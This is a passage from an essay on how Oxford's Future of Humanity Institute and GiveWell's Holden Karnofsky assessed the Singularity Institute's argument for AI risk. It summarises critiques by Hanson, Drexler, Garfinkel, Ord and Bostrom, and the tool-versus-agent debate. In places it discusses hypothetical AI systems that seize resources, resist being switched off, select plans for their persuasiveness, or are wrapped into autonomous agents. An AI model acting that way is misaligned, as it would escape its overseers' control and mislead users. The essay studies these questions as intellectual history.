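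Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is about which past events resemble the future one, and each has very few examples. Hanson cites three changes in the growth rate and one failed team, while Yudkowsky cites the human brain. Hanson's point about small insights is the more testable of the two arguments, because if he is right, progress in AI will come from many contributors and spread quickly among them. But his point would be much weaker if a machine could produce the thousands of small insights by itself, which is more or less what Yudkowsky was predicting.

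Hanson expected that emulated brains could make the whole economy grow far faster than it does now, but he objected to the word "local". If he is right, step 2 can hold in some form while step 3 fails, and it matters much less whether the first advanced AI has the right goals.

He made this case on a blog that FHI supported. MIRI, SI's successor, published the debate as a book, which introduces him on its opening page as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute "of Oxford University". Readers who took the Oxford name as a mark of credibility could have found it there, attached to the leading objection to SI's view.

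### Armstrong and Sotala on forecasts

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a claim SI's critics often used against it, that people who predict AI are usually wrong. They used 257 predictions that SI had collected, dating back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. The experts' dates were similar to the non-experts' and to those of earlier forecasts that had already failed.

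Armstrong and Sotala thought this unsurprising. People become good at judging things when they get quick feedback, and someone who predicts an event decades away gets none.

The result undermines confident predictions of a date, which SI had mostly avoided making. In its 2010 paper, SI conceded that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, and argued only that nobody could rule it out. The study therefore didn't refute any of the six steps of the argument. It was useful because it showed that an expert's opinion on whether human-level AI is coming soon is a bad reason to believe SI or to dismiss it. FHI also began surveying experts on the subject in 2011, and Sandberg sums up the main finding as a lack of consensus.

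Also in 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on the safety of an AI that only answers questions. They seriously examined this design as an alternative to the AI in SI's argument, which acts on its own.

### Drexler's alternative to a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), an FHI technical report, Eric Drexler disputed the unstated premise of SI's argument, that the dangerous machine would be an agent with plans of its own.

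Drexler started from how engineers build things. They make systems for particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and each system finishes its task within a limited time and budget. Developing new AI systems is itself a collection of such tasks. Engineers could automate them one at a time until AI development ran very fast, without any program rewriting itself or wanting anything. He called the result comprehensive AI services, a large set of systems that together could do anything a superintelligence could, including building new services on demand.

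In this picture, the intelligence explosion in step 2 could still happen, but across a whole industry. Step 5 would be much weaker, since a system that translates a text and stops has little reason to acquire resources or resist being switched off. Drexler accepted that people could still build dangerous agents, by choice or through carelessness, and could use the services themselves to do harm. But he argued that we could have most of the benefits of superintelligence without building such agents, and could use other advanced systems to guard against them.

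The obvious objection to Drexler's report is that people will want agents. A company that has to approve each step of a plan will lose to one that lets its AI carry the plan out, and a collection of services that runs a whole business may behave like an agent whatever its designers call it. The report may therefore describe a world that is possible and safer but hard to sustain. Sandberg, who is sympathetic to Drexler, says that Drexler "showed" that many situations hardly require a system with goals, and that the report prefigured many later developments in AI.

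Drexler's shared past with Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the Extropians evidently didn't make him agree with them for ever.

### Garfinkel's criticisms

Ben Garfinkel, a younger FHI researcher, examined Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments and concluded that they were weaker than their influence suggested. He explained his doubts in a 2018 talk, *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?*, and at greater length in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism.

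One of his objections was to the classic arguments' assumption that AI will go from fairly modest abilities to overwhelming ones in a single jump, which would make the first serious failure also the last. If abilities grow more gradually, engineers will see weaker systems misbehave in smaller ways, and will have the time and a strong commercial motive to learn how to fix them.

He also objected to the step from possible goals to probable ones. Bostrom's thesis is that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and that most of the goals one could write down would be bad for us. But engineers shape a system's abilities and goals in the same process, rather than picking the goals at random, and they normally keep working on the system until it does roughly what they want.

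Yudkowsky's own chapter contains a good example of this, although he used it for a different purpose. He points out that only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota's atoms would make a working car. Toyota still builds working cars because its designers aim to. We can therefore infer little from the number of possible bad designs about how often a competent designer will produce one.

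Yudkowsky answers that car designers understand cars, can test them and can recall the faulty ones. He expected AI researchers to accumulate working algorithms without knowing why they worked, and the decisive failure to come too quickly for a recall. So the second objection depends largely on the first. Garfinkel's point about engineers is strong if progress is gradual, but after a sudden jump engineers may never get the chance to learn.

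Garfinkel still wanted more people to work on the risk from AI, and he did not conclude that AI was safe. His complaint was largely that so few people had examined the arguments carefully before acting on them, which casts doubt on the assumption that Oxford had done so before 2014.

### Two estimates of the risk

Toby Ord, one of FHI's longest-serving philosophers, accepted much of SI's argument but was far less sure of the outcome. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten, the largest part of his total of about one in six for all causes. He warned that the figures were rough.

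Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die.

The two statements don't measure exactly the same thing. Ord's figure covers a century in which such an AI might never arrive, and it allows for people taking precautions. If the chance that it arrives is even, his one in ten implies a risk of about one in five once it does, which is still far below "most likely". But one in ten is an enormous risk by any ordinary standard, and a reader who saw only Ord's number would conclude that SI had been right to worry. Ord's estimate implies less confidence than SI had, but it supports SI's choice of subject.

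### Bostrom on whether and when to build it

Bostrom has since moved further from MIRI, which now wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. In a 2025 paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he assumed that someone would build advanced AI and considered letting investors around the world buy shares in the companies building it, so that the gains and some of the influence would spread widely.

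In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he wrote that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ageing, which will kill nearly everyone now alive unless medicine improves radically.

His simplest calculation asks only how long people alive today can expect to live. Suppose that they have about 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a young adult, which would raise the figure to about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that the machine kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy whenever

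(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97 per cent.

This result comes almost entirely from the choice of what to count. The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born and compares building the machine now with never building it. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research can reduce the risk over time, which makes some delay worthwhile. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use. He also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

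The paper departs sharply from MIRI's policy but less from SI's account of the danger, since Bostrom's argument would work even if he thought the danger very great. He had long known that how much delay to accept depends on whose lives one counts. Someone who gives full weight to future generations, as he often had in earlier work, should accept a long delay for even a small improvement in safety.

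### Whether the dissent came too late

The strongest of these objections do little to defend FHI's influence between 2008 and 2014. Drexler's report, Garfinkel's talk and Ord's estimate all came at least four years after *Superintelligence*, and Bostrom's paper on timing came after FHI had closed. By then the subject was respectable, and an FHI researcher could doubt parts of the argument without putting the whole field at risk. Hanson, the one forceful critic from the earlier period, worked at George Mason University and held an unpaid title at Oxford. FHI deserves some credit for keeping him as an associate, but Oxford did not fund the work behind his objections.

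FHI's choice of staff is another reason why its employees' failure to reject SI's argument is little evidence that the argument is sound. FHI hired Armstrong and Dewey to work on AI safety, and most people who apply for such a post already think AI is dangerous.

However, the Oxford researchers revised the ideas even in the early period, contrary to the premise. Bostrom weakened Omohundro's claim about what all advanced AIs would do, listed exceptions to his own argument about stable goals, and presented alternatives alongside SI's proposal for choosing values. Armstrong looked for a way to make an AI's goals correctable. Both were employed by Oxford when they published these changes to steps 4, 5 and 6. They kept, nearly intact, the conclusion that a superintelligence would probably be disastrous unless someone solved the problem of its goals in advance.

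How much this matters depends on what outsiders concluded from the Oxford connection. Those who thought the argument deserved examination were relying on real work by Bostrom, who had made it much easier to examine, but it was a mistake to think that Oxford had examined the argument and found it sound. In 2012 a donor could read Bostrom's two theses, with their qualifications, and Hanson's objections on a public blog, but could apparently find no paper in which a salaried FHI researcher argued that SI was wrong.

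## GiveWell's assessment of 2011 and 2012

The fourth premise is that Oxford's name made SI's arguments more believable to outsiders. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell is a good person to start with, because he published his thinking about SI several times between 2010 and 2012 and said what would change his mind. People kept asking GiveWell whether SI deserved their money, so he had a practical reason to get the answer right. He also knew who Bostrom was. If Oxford's name made SI's argument more believable to him, he had many chances to say so.

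### What Karnofsky already believed in 2010

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. So eight months before he interviewed SI, he already thought the subject deserved serious examination. He did not think SI was a good choice for a donor.

He wrote that everything he knew about the matter came from LessWrong, *Overcoming Bias* and a conversation with SI's president, Michael Vassar. FHI had supported *Overcoming Bias*, so Oxford may have had a small part in bringing the subject to his attention, though he didn't mention the connection.

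In the comments he explained what held him back. A reader, Nick Beckstead, argued that a small chance of success need not put a donor off. A voter in an American swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but voting is still reasonable. An effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would cut it by one in a billion on average. With seven billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about seven lives.

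Karnofsky replied that he would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he was confident in the figure, so he wasn't objecting to small probabilities. With SI he had no idea of the probability, except that it seemed very low, and he thought it would be foolish to decide on the size of the stakes alone. He called this a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone tells a story with no evidence but with stakes so large that the listener seems obliged to pay.

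A donor in this position needs another way to judge whether a charity is likely to succeed, and the opinions of well-qualified people are an obvious one.

### The interview of February 2011

When Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from SI, he told them that he accepted many of their most controversial views. He agreed that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a friendly one, if someone could build it first, would do immense good, but he doubted that SI's work would help bring this about. Because he knew so little about AI, he gave his own doubts little weight and looked instead at the views of people who should know more. According to his notes, the famous ones mostly ignored SI's arguments, and those he knew personally disagreed with SI for much the same reasons he did.

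Karnofsky added that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with SI, such as by speaking at the Singularity Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. He drew this distinction between association and endorsement without prompting. Someone who discounts a Summit speaker for this reason would presumably also discount most of SI's ties to FHI, such as a place on a conference programme or an unpaid title.

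SI's representatives answered that some quite impressive people did endorse SI, and named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as probably the biggest two. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to SI's ideas. He found none and became a donor. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn and said that talking to him might help change his own mind.

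SI's representatives did not name Bostrom, although SI's Wikipedia entry listed him first among its advisers two months later. They also did not name David Chalmers, whose article had come out the year before. They may have guessed that Karnofsky, who had worked at a hedge fund, would care more about entrepreneurs than philosophers. Still, if they had regarded Oxford as their best credential, they would have had good reason to mention it then.

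Karnofsky then said that SI would also be more credible if it had done something "impressive", meaning something that many people had attempted and few had managed. His examples were patents, publications and commercially viable inventions. SI had some publications, but they were in philosophy, which he considered "of questionable relevance". He didn't think SI's mission strictly required any of these, but he reasoned that people with rare insight into intelligence ought to be able to turn it into something others would recognise, such as better software for translation or speech recognition.

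This was a problem for SI's plan to gain prestige by publishing, because most of the papers its staff later wrote with FHI researchers were philosophy or forecasting.

### Jaan Tallinn and the idea of tool AI

Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by phone in May 2011, and they argued by email until late June. The exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published contains the first full version of Karnofsky's main objection to SI. He asked why an advanced AI should act on the world at all, when it could work like the route-planning program Google Maps. He sketched a program that would go through four steps:

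1. Work out from the user's request what would count as a good result.
2. Predict, from a fixed set of data, what each possible action would lead to.
3. Score each action by how good its predicted result is.
4. Show the user the best action and its likely consequences.

An AI that acts on its own could share the first three steps and differ only in the fourth, carrying out the best action instead of displaying it. Karnofsky later called the AI that displays its answer a *tool* and the one that acts an *agent*. He saw no reason for a tool to seize resources or deceive anyone, just as Google Maps does not take control of the car.

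Tallinn's best reply was that someone could easily convert such a tool into one that acts on its own, by attaching a short "master" program that kept asking it for the best next step and then took that step. His example was a program that repeatedly asked which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that only a greedy or malicious person would do this, and that such a person would ignore research on Friendly AI anyway. His answer addresses deliberate misuse well but is weaker on accidents, which Tallinn also had in mind. By the end, Tallinn put the chance that things would go as Karnofsky expected at under 10 per cent, and probably under 1 per cent. Karnofsky considered a tool by far the most likely form for a sudden advanced AI to take, because nearly all existing software already worked that way.

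Tallinn mentioned Bostrom several times in his exchange with Karnofsky. He quoted Bostrom's remark that greater intelligence makes a system safer while it is dumb and more dangerous once it is smart. He also borrowed a classification from Bostrom's forthcoming book, which divides advanced AIs into oracles that answer questions, genies that grant wishes and sovereigns that act on an open-ended mandate. Tallinn offered to run Karnofsky's arguments by Bostrom, whom he hoped to meet the following week. Karnofsky replied that he thought of his program as a kind of oracle, but he did not respond to the offer. Karnofsky therefore already knew of Bostrom when he left him out of his later review.

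Tallinn also reported an endorsement from Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google and so had the right technical background. At a conference in Oxford, Looks had said that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, SI's founder, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Oxford's role was to provide a platform for this praise. Karnofsky didn't respond to the quotation. Later in the call he said that he saw few technical credentials at SI, and Tallinn, a programmer himself, vouched for the staff's intelligence.

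Karnofsky wrote in one of his emails that, to be persuaded SI was working on the right problems, he would need either a convincing argument or "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". Bostrom's agreement could have contributed to such a consensus, but one philosopher, or even one institute, could not have supplied it alone.

### Three objections to SI's argument

Karnofsky posted his review on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. GiveWell had recently widened its scope beyond areas such as international aid, so it could have recommended SI.

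"GiveWell's assessment" is a slightly misleading name for the review. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend SI, and its other staff agreed. But Karnofsky warned that they had not necessarily engaged with each of his arguments, which readers should attribute to him alone. The probabilities and the criticisms of SI's reasoning are therefore Karnofsky's own opinions, and he later changed his mind about some of them.

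His first objection was that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He asked readers to suppose that SI had built an AI far beyond human intelligence, had what it considered an airtight argument that the AI's goals were safe, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent if SI then switched the AI on. The programmers might have specified their values wrongly, or specified them correctly without seeing that they would lead to catastrophe. The AI might also have a mistaken model of the world that nobody noticed until it had begun to change things. Cryptographers, who can learn from each failure, still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong after decades of practice, whereas SI's plan left no room for a failed first attempt.

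SI could accept most of this, because its own argument depends on how hard it is to get the goals right. The objection is damaging only if there is a safer alternative, so Karnofsky put most of his effort into the case for tool AI. He complained that SI had published practically nothing on why an advanced AI would have to be an agent. SI had left that premise unstated in its six-step argument, and Drexler made a fuller case against it at FHI seven years later. Karnofsky argued that if tools were possible, people could use them to study the safety problem and to test any set of goals before giving it to an agent. In his view, SI was encouraging the more dangerous approach by concentrating on agents.

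Finally, he thought that SI's scenario required too many specific things to happen. More limited AI systems might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless by the time anyone needed it. Or the distinction between an intelligent machine and a friendly one might never be as sharp as SI supposed. The programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers that a well-informed person would give, so making it more intelligent meant making it more useful. Karnofsky thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

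Karnofsky didn't combine the two probabilities, which are about different things. If both are right, and the danger is just as great in the cases where SI's distinction does matter, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the distinction matters and that a Friendly AI built by SI would turn out well. Karnofsky rejected the argument that even a 1 per cent chance of saving humanity is worth a great deal, because he thought SI's work would probably have no effect and that any effect it did have would increase the risk. Neither figure comes from data, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for the Friendly AI figure.

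He listed several doubts that he considered less serious, such as whether advanced AI would come soon and whether it would be as powerful as SI thought. He also wondered whether a hostile AI would prefer to negotiate. People, for example, have failed to eradicate mosquitoes in much of the world and might prefer an honest trade with them if that were possible. If these had been his only objections, he wrote, he would have found SI's case strong enough to justify investment.

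### SI as an organisation

Karnofsky's complaints about SI itself were at least as damaging as those about its argument. He wrote that he would be very wary of funding an organisation that seemed so poorly suited to its task, even if he fully accepted its mission and saw no other group doing comparable work.

He thought SI avoided tests it might fail. It had few goals that an outsider could hold it to, and some that were too vague to be useful, such as publishing more papers. He also saw no good evidence for its supporters' belief that they were unusually rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences and enjoyed them, but compared them to sensible essays on what makes a good basketball player, which wouldn't show that the writer could play. Believing oneself unusually rational is also convenient, because it suggests that people who reject one's arguments must be reasoning badly.

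To Karnofsky, SI seemed to spend much of its time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books instead of research on AI. He considered the 2009 theft, which amounted to about 22 per cent of that year's budget, a major failure of hiring, financial controls or both, and SI had not explained it publicly to his satisfaction. However, he liked the new leadership under Muehlhauser and expected some improvement.

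He still called the reduction of global catastrophic risks, especially those that could cause human extinction, a "relatively high-potential cause", and GiveWell planned to investigate it. He suggested that donors who wanted to give to this cause immediately use a donor-advised fund, which would let them make grants later. He added that donors should not fund an organisation just because it was the only one working on a cause.

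FHI also worked on existential risk and wanted donations. Donors who cared about SI's subject but distrusted its management might have seen an Oxford institute as the natural alternative, yet Karnofsky told them to wait. He may have been unwilling to suggest a group that GiveWell hadn't evaluated. But if he had thought Oxford's name was a strong sign of quality, he would probably have at least mentioned FHI here.

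### The missing endorsement

Under the heading "Lack of impressive endorsements", Karnofsky argued that SI should have attracted more impressive supporters if it had argued well for such momentous claims. People had pointed him to Thiel and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he knew of no statement on record in which either agreed with SI's specific views. He suspected from watching them at Singularity Summits that they disagreed. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the view that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky's views would have shifted "somewhat" if the two men had clearly endorsed SI's arguments and the importance of research on Friendly AI.

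Karnofsky mentioned neither Bostrom nor Oxford in this passage. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because he didn't mention Tallinn there either, even though Tallinn had defended SI against him over dozens of pages and Karnofsky cited their exchange elsewhere in the same review. He seems to have been responding to the names that SI's supporters gave him most often, and Bostrom's was apparently not among them.

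GiveWell may also have had no suitable statement from Bostrom to discuss. In 2003 he had written that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, but that fell some way short of endorsing SI's research programme. His article with Muehlhauser on why we need Friendly AI came out after the review.

Karnofsky did discuss one Oxford paper. When he asked for SI's best account of its basic position, people sent him to the chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon. They dismissed the idea of an AI that only answers questions because it had dangers of its own, and cited the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. This is close to the claim about borrowed legitimacy, because SI's staff needed support for a step in their argument and cited three researchers at Oxford.

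The Oxford affiliation did not persuade Karnofsky. He objected that the paper seemed to assume a question-answering AI would be an agent trapped in a box, with goals of its own, and did not consider that it could be a tool. He saw this as another example of SI's mistake, and made the same complaint about Omohundro, who had defined AI as a system with goals.

### The replies from Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky

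Muehlhauser read a draft of the review and told Karnofsky that its complaints were generally either correct or ones that SI had not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in SI's favour. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if SI's director or a majority of its board authorised them.

Yudkowsky argued in reply that a tool AI would need much the same safety work as an agent, because someone would still have to make sure that its model of the world and of the user was right. Even showing the user the answer, which sounds harmless, poses difficulties. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If no human can check the prediction, the user has to trust it. If the designers build the tool to favor plans that people will understand and approve, it may select plans because they are persuasive.

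He also denied that SI had been negligent in not discussing tool AI. He wrote that many well-known people had thought about the dangers of AI, and that none of them had seen tool AI as the obvious solution. His examples, none of whom were from FHI, included the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, Demis Hassabis, who was then building an AI company, and several science fiction writers.

Muehlhauser answered the rest in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). On tools, he added that agents would be more powerful and therefore tempting to build, so even if the first six teams were careful, the seventh might not be. He also denied that SI's case depended on a sudden intelligence explosion. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what we want, and that people could start work now on making a good outcome more likely. This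 argument is more modest than SI's six steps and much easier to accept.

He conceded that Karnofsky's criticism about endorsements was "generally true" and said that SI hadn't tried very hard to get any. He thought the best evidence of recognition was the leading AI textbook, in which Russell and Norvig discussed Friendly AI and ignored the larger academic field of machine ethics. When SI's director named something impressive, he too chose recognition from AI researchers over the connection with Oxford. He mentioned Oxford's credibility elsewhere, when explaining how FHI and SI complemented each other. He also granted that FHI had more of the "objectively impressive" achievements that Karnofsky wanted, including peer-reviewed papers and major awards for Bostrom, but he didn't claim them for SI.

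He did rely on Bostrom to argue that the cause was important. His reply begins with a long quotation from Bostrom on how many future lives would be lost to extinction. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a century, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives still to come. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind.

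In his response, Karnofsky singled out this sentence as one he disagreed with. He didn't mention that it came from an Oxford professor. He also rejected the idea that SI only had to be better than other groups working on AI risk, because he thought donors should compare it with every charity seeking their money.

Karnofsky accepted that some of his criticisms lost force if SI's purpose was to assemble experts on the whole problem of AI risk rather than carry out one particular plan. But he argued that this raised the standard SI had to meet. A group with a narrow task can show whether it has done it, but one with a very broad task is asking donors to trust its people, and so needs stronger evidence that they are exceptional. Muehlhauser had offered the Sequences, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and the Singularity Summit as evidence. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not find them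 sufficient.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued to argue about tools in the comments, using AIXI, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Karnofsky suggested that programmers could keep the part that makes predictions and have it report them to a person. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, and that its programmers couldn't tell what its internal calculations referred to. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't work the way he thinks either, but its designers had still given it a display he could understand. Neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about AIXI, but it didn't settle whether more ordinary software would have the same problem.

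### Why Oxford counted for so little with Karnofsky

Karnofsky never explained why he left Oxford out. He cared about reputation in general. He asked for endorsements, counted prestigious awards as evidence of good judgment, and said that a consensus of better-informed people would influence him. If a statement from Thiel could have shifted his views a little, it would be odd for a statement from an Oxford professor to count for nothing. Still, the affiliation may have carried no weight with him, since he judged the Oxford paper and Bostrom's claim about existential risk by their content and rejected both.

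Karnofsky may instead have thought that Oxford offered the wrong kind of expertise. His remark about philosophy in the 2011 interview and his complaint about technical credentials both support this. The view would have been reasonable, because several of his objections concerned how people build software. But he didn't apply this standard consistently. Thiel was an investor with no special knowledge of AI, while Looks, who had exactly the right background, had praised Yudkowsky without any visible effect on Karnofsky.

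The remaining possibility is that Karnofsky grouped FHI with SI. He had good reason to, since an SI donor kept quoting Bostrom to him and he found that the Oxford paper made the same assumption he criticised in SI's work. Open Philanthropy's (2013) notes on a conversation with Carl Shulman list Bostrom and FHI in the community that explicitly works on existential risk. But the notes are poor evidence of what Karnofsky thought in 2012, because they date from the following year and record a conversation with someone who had ties to both institutes. If he did group FHI with SI, he was right to discount its agreement with SI.

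The explanations based on expertise and on shared allegiance are compatible, and together they fit the evidence better than the idea that Oxford meant nothing to Karnofsky. Support from a philosopher known to share SI's outlook would have given him little new information. Whatever his reasons, nothing he published in these years suggests that the Oxford connection raised his opinion of SI's argument, which counts against the fourth premise in his case.

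He was an unusual reader, though. He spent about two years on the question, read most of what SI had published, and followed a citation to the Oxford paper to check whether it supported the point. A donor with only one evening to research SI would have had much more use for an easy shortcut such as Oxford's name.

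## Why GiveWell's leaders later took AI risk seriously

By 2016 Karnofsky considered AI risk an outstanding cause for a philanthropist. GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs in 2011 to look at causes with less solid evidence, and this grew into Open Philanthropy. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to MIRI, the charity Karnofsky had declined to recommend four years earlier, when it was still called SI.

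The case is useful because Karnofsky judged the same idea twice. If Oxford's name changed his mind, there should be some sign of it in what happened between the two judgments. He gave his own account of the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long 2016 essay. He explained that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few key people, including him, a large say in which causes it chose, so his change of mind explains much of the organisation's.

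### How Karnofsky reinterpreted the experts' silence

Soon after he first heard SI's argument in 2007, Karnofsky accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. He held back because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed SI. He assumed that an important subject would have a community of experts, and that if the experts on this one ignored SI, they probably had a strong objection they hadn't bothered to write down. His distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at that objection.

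He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues either had no interest in SI's concerns or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the concerns. In June 2014 he wrote that his best guess was that there was a "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful".

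Karnofsky dates the biggest change to the publication of *Superintelligence* that summer. He had skimmed the book beforehand and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though more clearly and carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a good deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that aligning an AI's values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak to him, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool argument. A conference in early 2015 completed the change.

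Bostrom's book affected Karnofsky mainly as a test. AI researchers might have had a decisive objection to SI's arguments but never thought SI worth answering. A widely read book with the same message would give them a reason to state it. No such objection appeared, so Karnofsky concluded that there probably wasn't one. He could conclude this without giving any weight to Bostrom's authority. But the test worked only if AI researchers noticed the book, and they were probably more likely to notice one by an Oxford professor than a paper on a charity's website. Bostrom's Oxford affiliation could therefore have helped persuade Karnofsky even if it didn't impress him.

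He eventually gave up his initial assumption and came to think that no established field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom, an Oxford professor, or the relevant staff at MIRI, a charity. He did not rank either above the other.

### Arguments, conversations, trust and standing

Karnofsky's reasons fall into four groups, and Oxford could have played some part in three of them.

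| Kind of reason | What Karnofsky mentioned | Oxford's possible part |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Progress in machine learning made agents look easier to build than tools | None that he mentioned |
| Conversations with people in AI | Friends said that many points in *Superintelligence* were new to their colleagues | Bostrom's book gave them something to react to |
| Trust in particular people | Carl Shulman's reasoning, the staff of MIRI and FHI, and effective altruists in general | FHI employed some of these people and gave others titles |
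| Institutional standing | Public figures and Russell took the book seriously, and MIRI became better run | Bostrom was an Oxford professor, though Karnofsky does not give this as a reason |

The argument about machine learning weakened Karnofsky's main objection of 2012. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what its actions achieve, so the system acts from the beginning. It is also very hard to find out how a deep neural network reaches its answers, and the tool he had proposed depended on people being able to inspect its reasoning before acting on its answers. He had known in 2012 that transparency might be difficult and agents might be easier to build, but had thought both unlikely. The excitement about the new methods changed his mind, and presumably would have done so even if FHI had never existed.

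Karnofsky's trust grew more slowly. He had long believed that SI's supporters relied on the idea that any chance of saving humanity, however tiny, justified a donation. As he got to know MIRI's and FHI's senior staff, he found they seldom argued this way. They usually claimed that the key scenarios had a probability of at least 1 or 10 per cent, and expected to have to give reasons. Shulman impressed him most, by reading the literature as critically as GiveWell did. Shulman had an FHI title, but he probably received it about five years after Karnofsky began meeting him in 2007.

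Karnofsky also became less impressed by success in general. He had once wanted to become more like people with conventional achievements, but by 2016 he thought such people, including successful machine learning researchers, were often too busy to think carefully about questions outside their own work. This change makes it unlikely that a university's name persuaded him.

All of this is Karnofsky's own account. He asked himself whether he had rejected SI's ideas to avoid associating with low-status people, and it didn't feel that way to him. If he was wrong, an Oxford professor's book could have made him more comfortable with the ideas without his noticing.

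### What the conversations of 2013 and 2014 add

Records from before the book appeared are less likely to be influenced by hindsight. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* summarizes an interview about catastrophic risks by two of Karnofsky's colleagues, and identifies Shulman only as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute. He had worked for SI for years, but a reader who didn't know that would have taken his views as those of someone at Oxford.

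Shulman argued that AI differs from other dangers because a hostile AI would become more capable with time, whereas the effects of a nuclear winter, for example, would fade and give survivors a chance to recover. He suggested works on the likelihood of extinction, including Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a survey by FHI, papers on FHI's website, and books by outsiders such as the astronomer Martin Rees. He warned that people who think the risks are large are more likely to publish estimates of them. Much of the literature he recommended to GiveWell's staff came from Oxford.

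Karnofsky's own position is clearer from *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), a transcript from that January. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before funding work on risks such as bioterrorism and AI. Karnofsky answered that he would need less than GiveWell's partner foundation, Good Ventures, already had, and that "we're probably going to do something". But he still thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. So he was willing to spend money on catastrophic risks about six months before *Superintelligence* came out, and the book can explain only his later concern about AI in particular.

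The transcript also contains Karnofsky's bluntest remarks about Bostrom. For years people had answered his questions about existential risk by sending him to "Astronomical Waste", a short essay with one of Bostrom's best-known arguments, about how much value humanity would lose if it never settled other stars. Karnofsky complained that the essay had "no caveats" and reached its conclusion without addressing whether anyone was already working on the risks. He said this experience had long made him less interested in the whole community than he might have been. Bostrom's Oxford affiliation had not prevented that reaction. Yudkowsky reread the essay over lunch and found nothing wrong in it, but agreed that a caveat would have helped.

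Muehlhauser suggested that Karnofsky might also disagree with Bostrom's view of how AI works, which Muehlhauser considered less narrow than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky doubted that he and Bostrom disagreed much, saying that Bostrom "just says it in a much nicer fashion". If so, Bostrom's manner could explain some of the success that people attribute to his university.

The three also discussed whether humanity would ever colonise the stars. Karnofsky said that he would easily change his mind if the people who knew about the subject disagreed with him, but that thought experiments seldom persuaded him. Philosophers rely heavily on thought experiments, so they would have had trouble winning him over by their usual methods.

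*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records the FHI academic manager's list of the institute's recent achievements. He credited FHI with having "helped create legitimacy for and interest in" the idea of reducing existential risk, which had led to new centres at Cambridge and MIT. He also credited its researchers with raising awareness of AI risk among academics, which had led to Russell's active involvement.

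The second claim matters because Russell's agreement helped persuade Karnofsky. If Ó hÉigeartaigh was right, Oxford influenced Karnofsky partly through Russell, a respected AI researcher in California. But Ó hÉigeartaigh was explaining what FHI could do with more money, so he had a reason to describe its influence generously. Russell had also discussed Yudkowsky's ideas in his textbook several years earlier.

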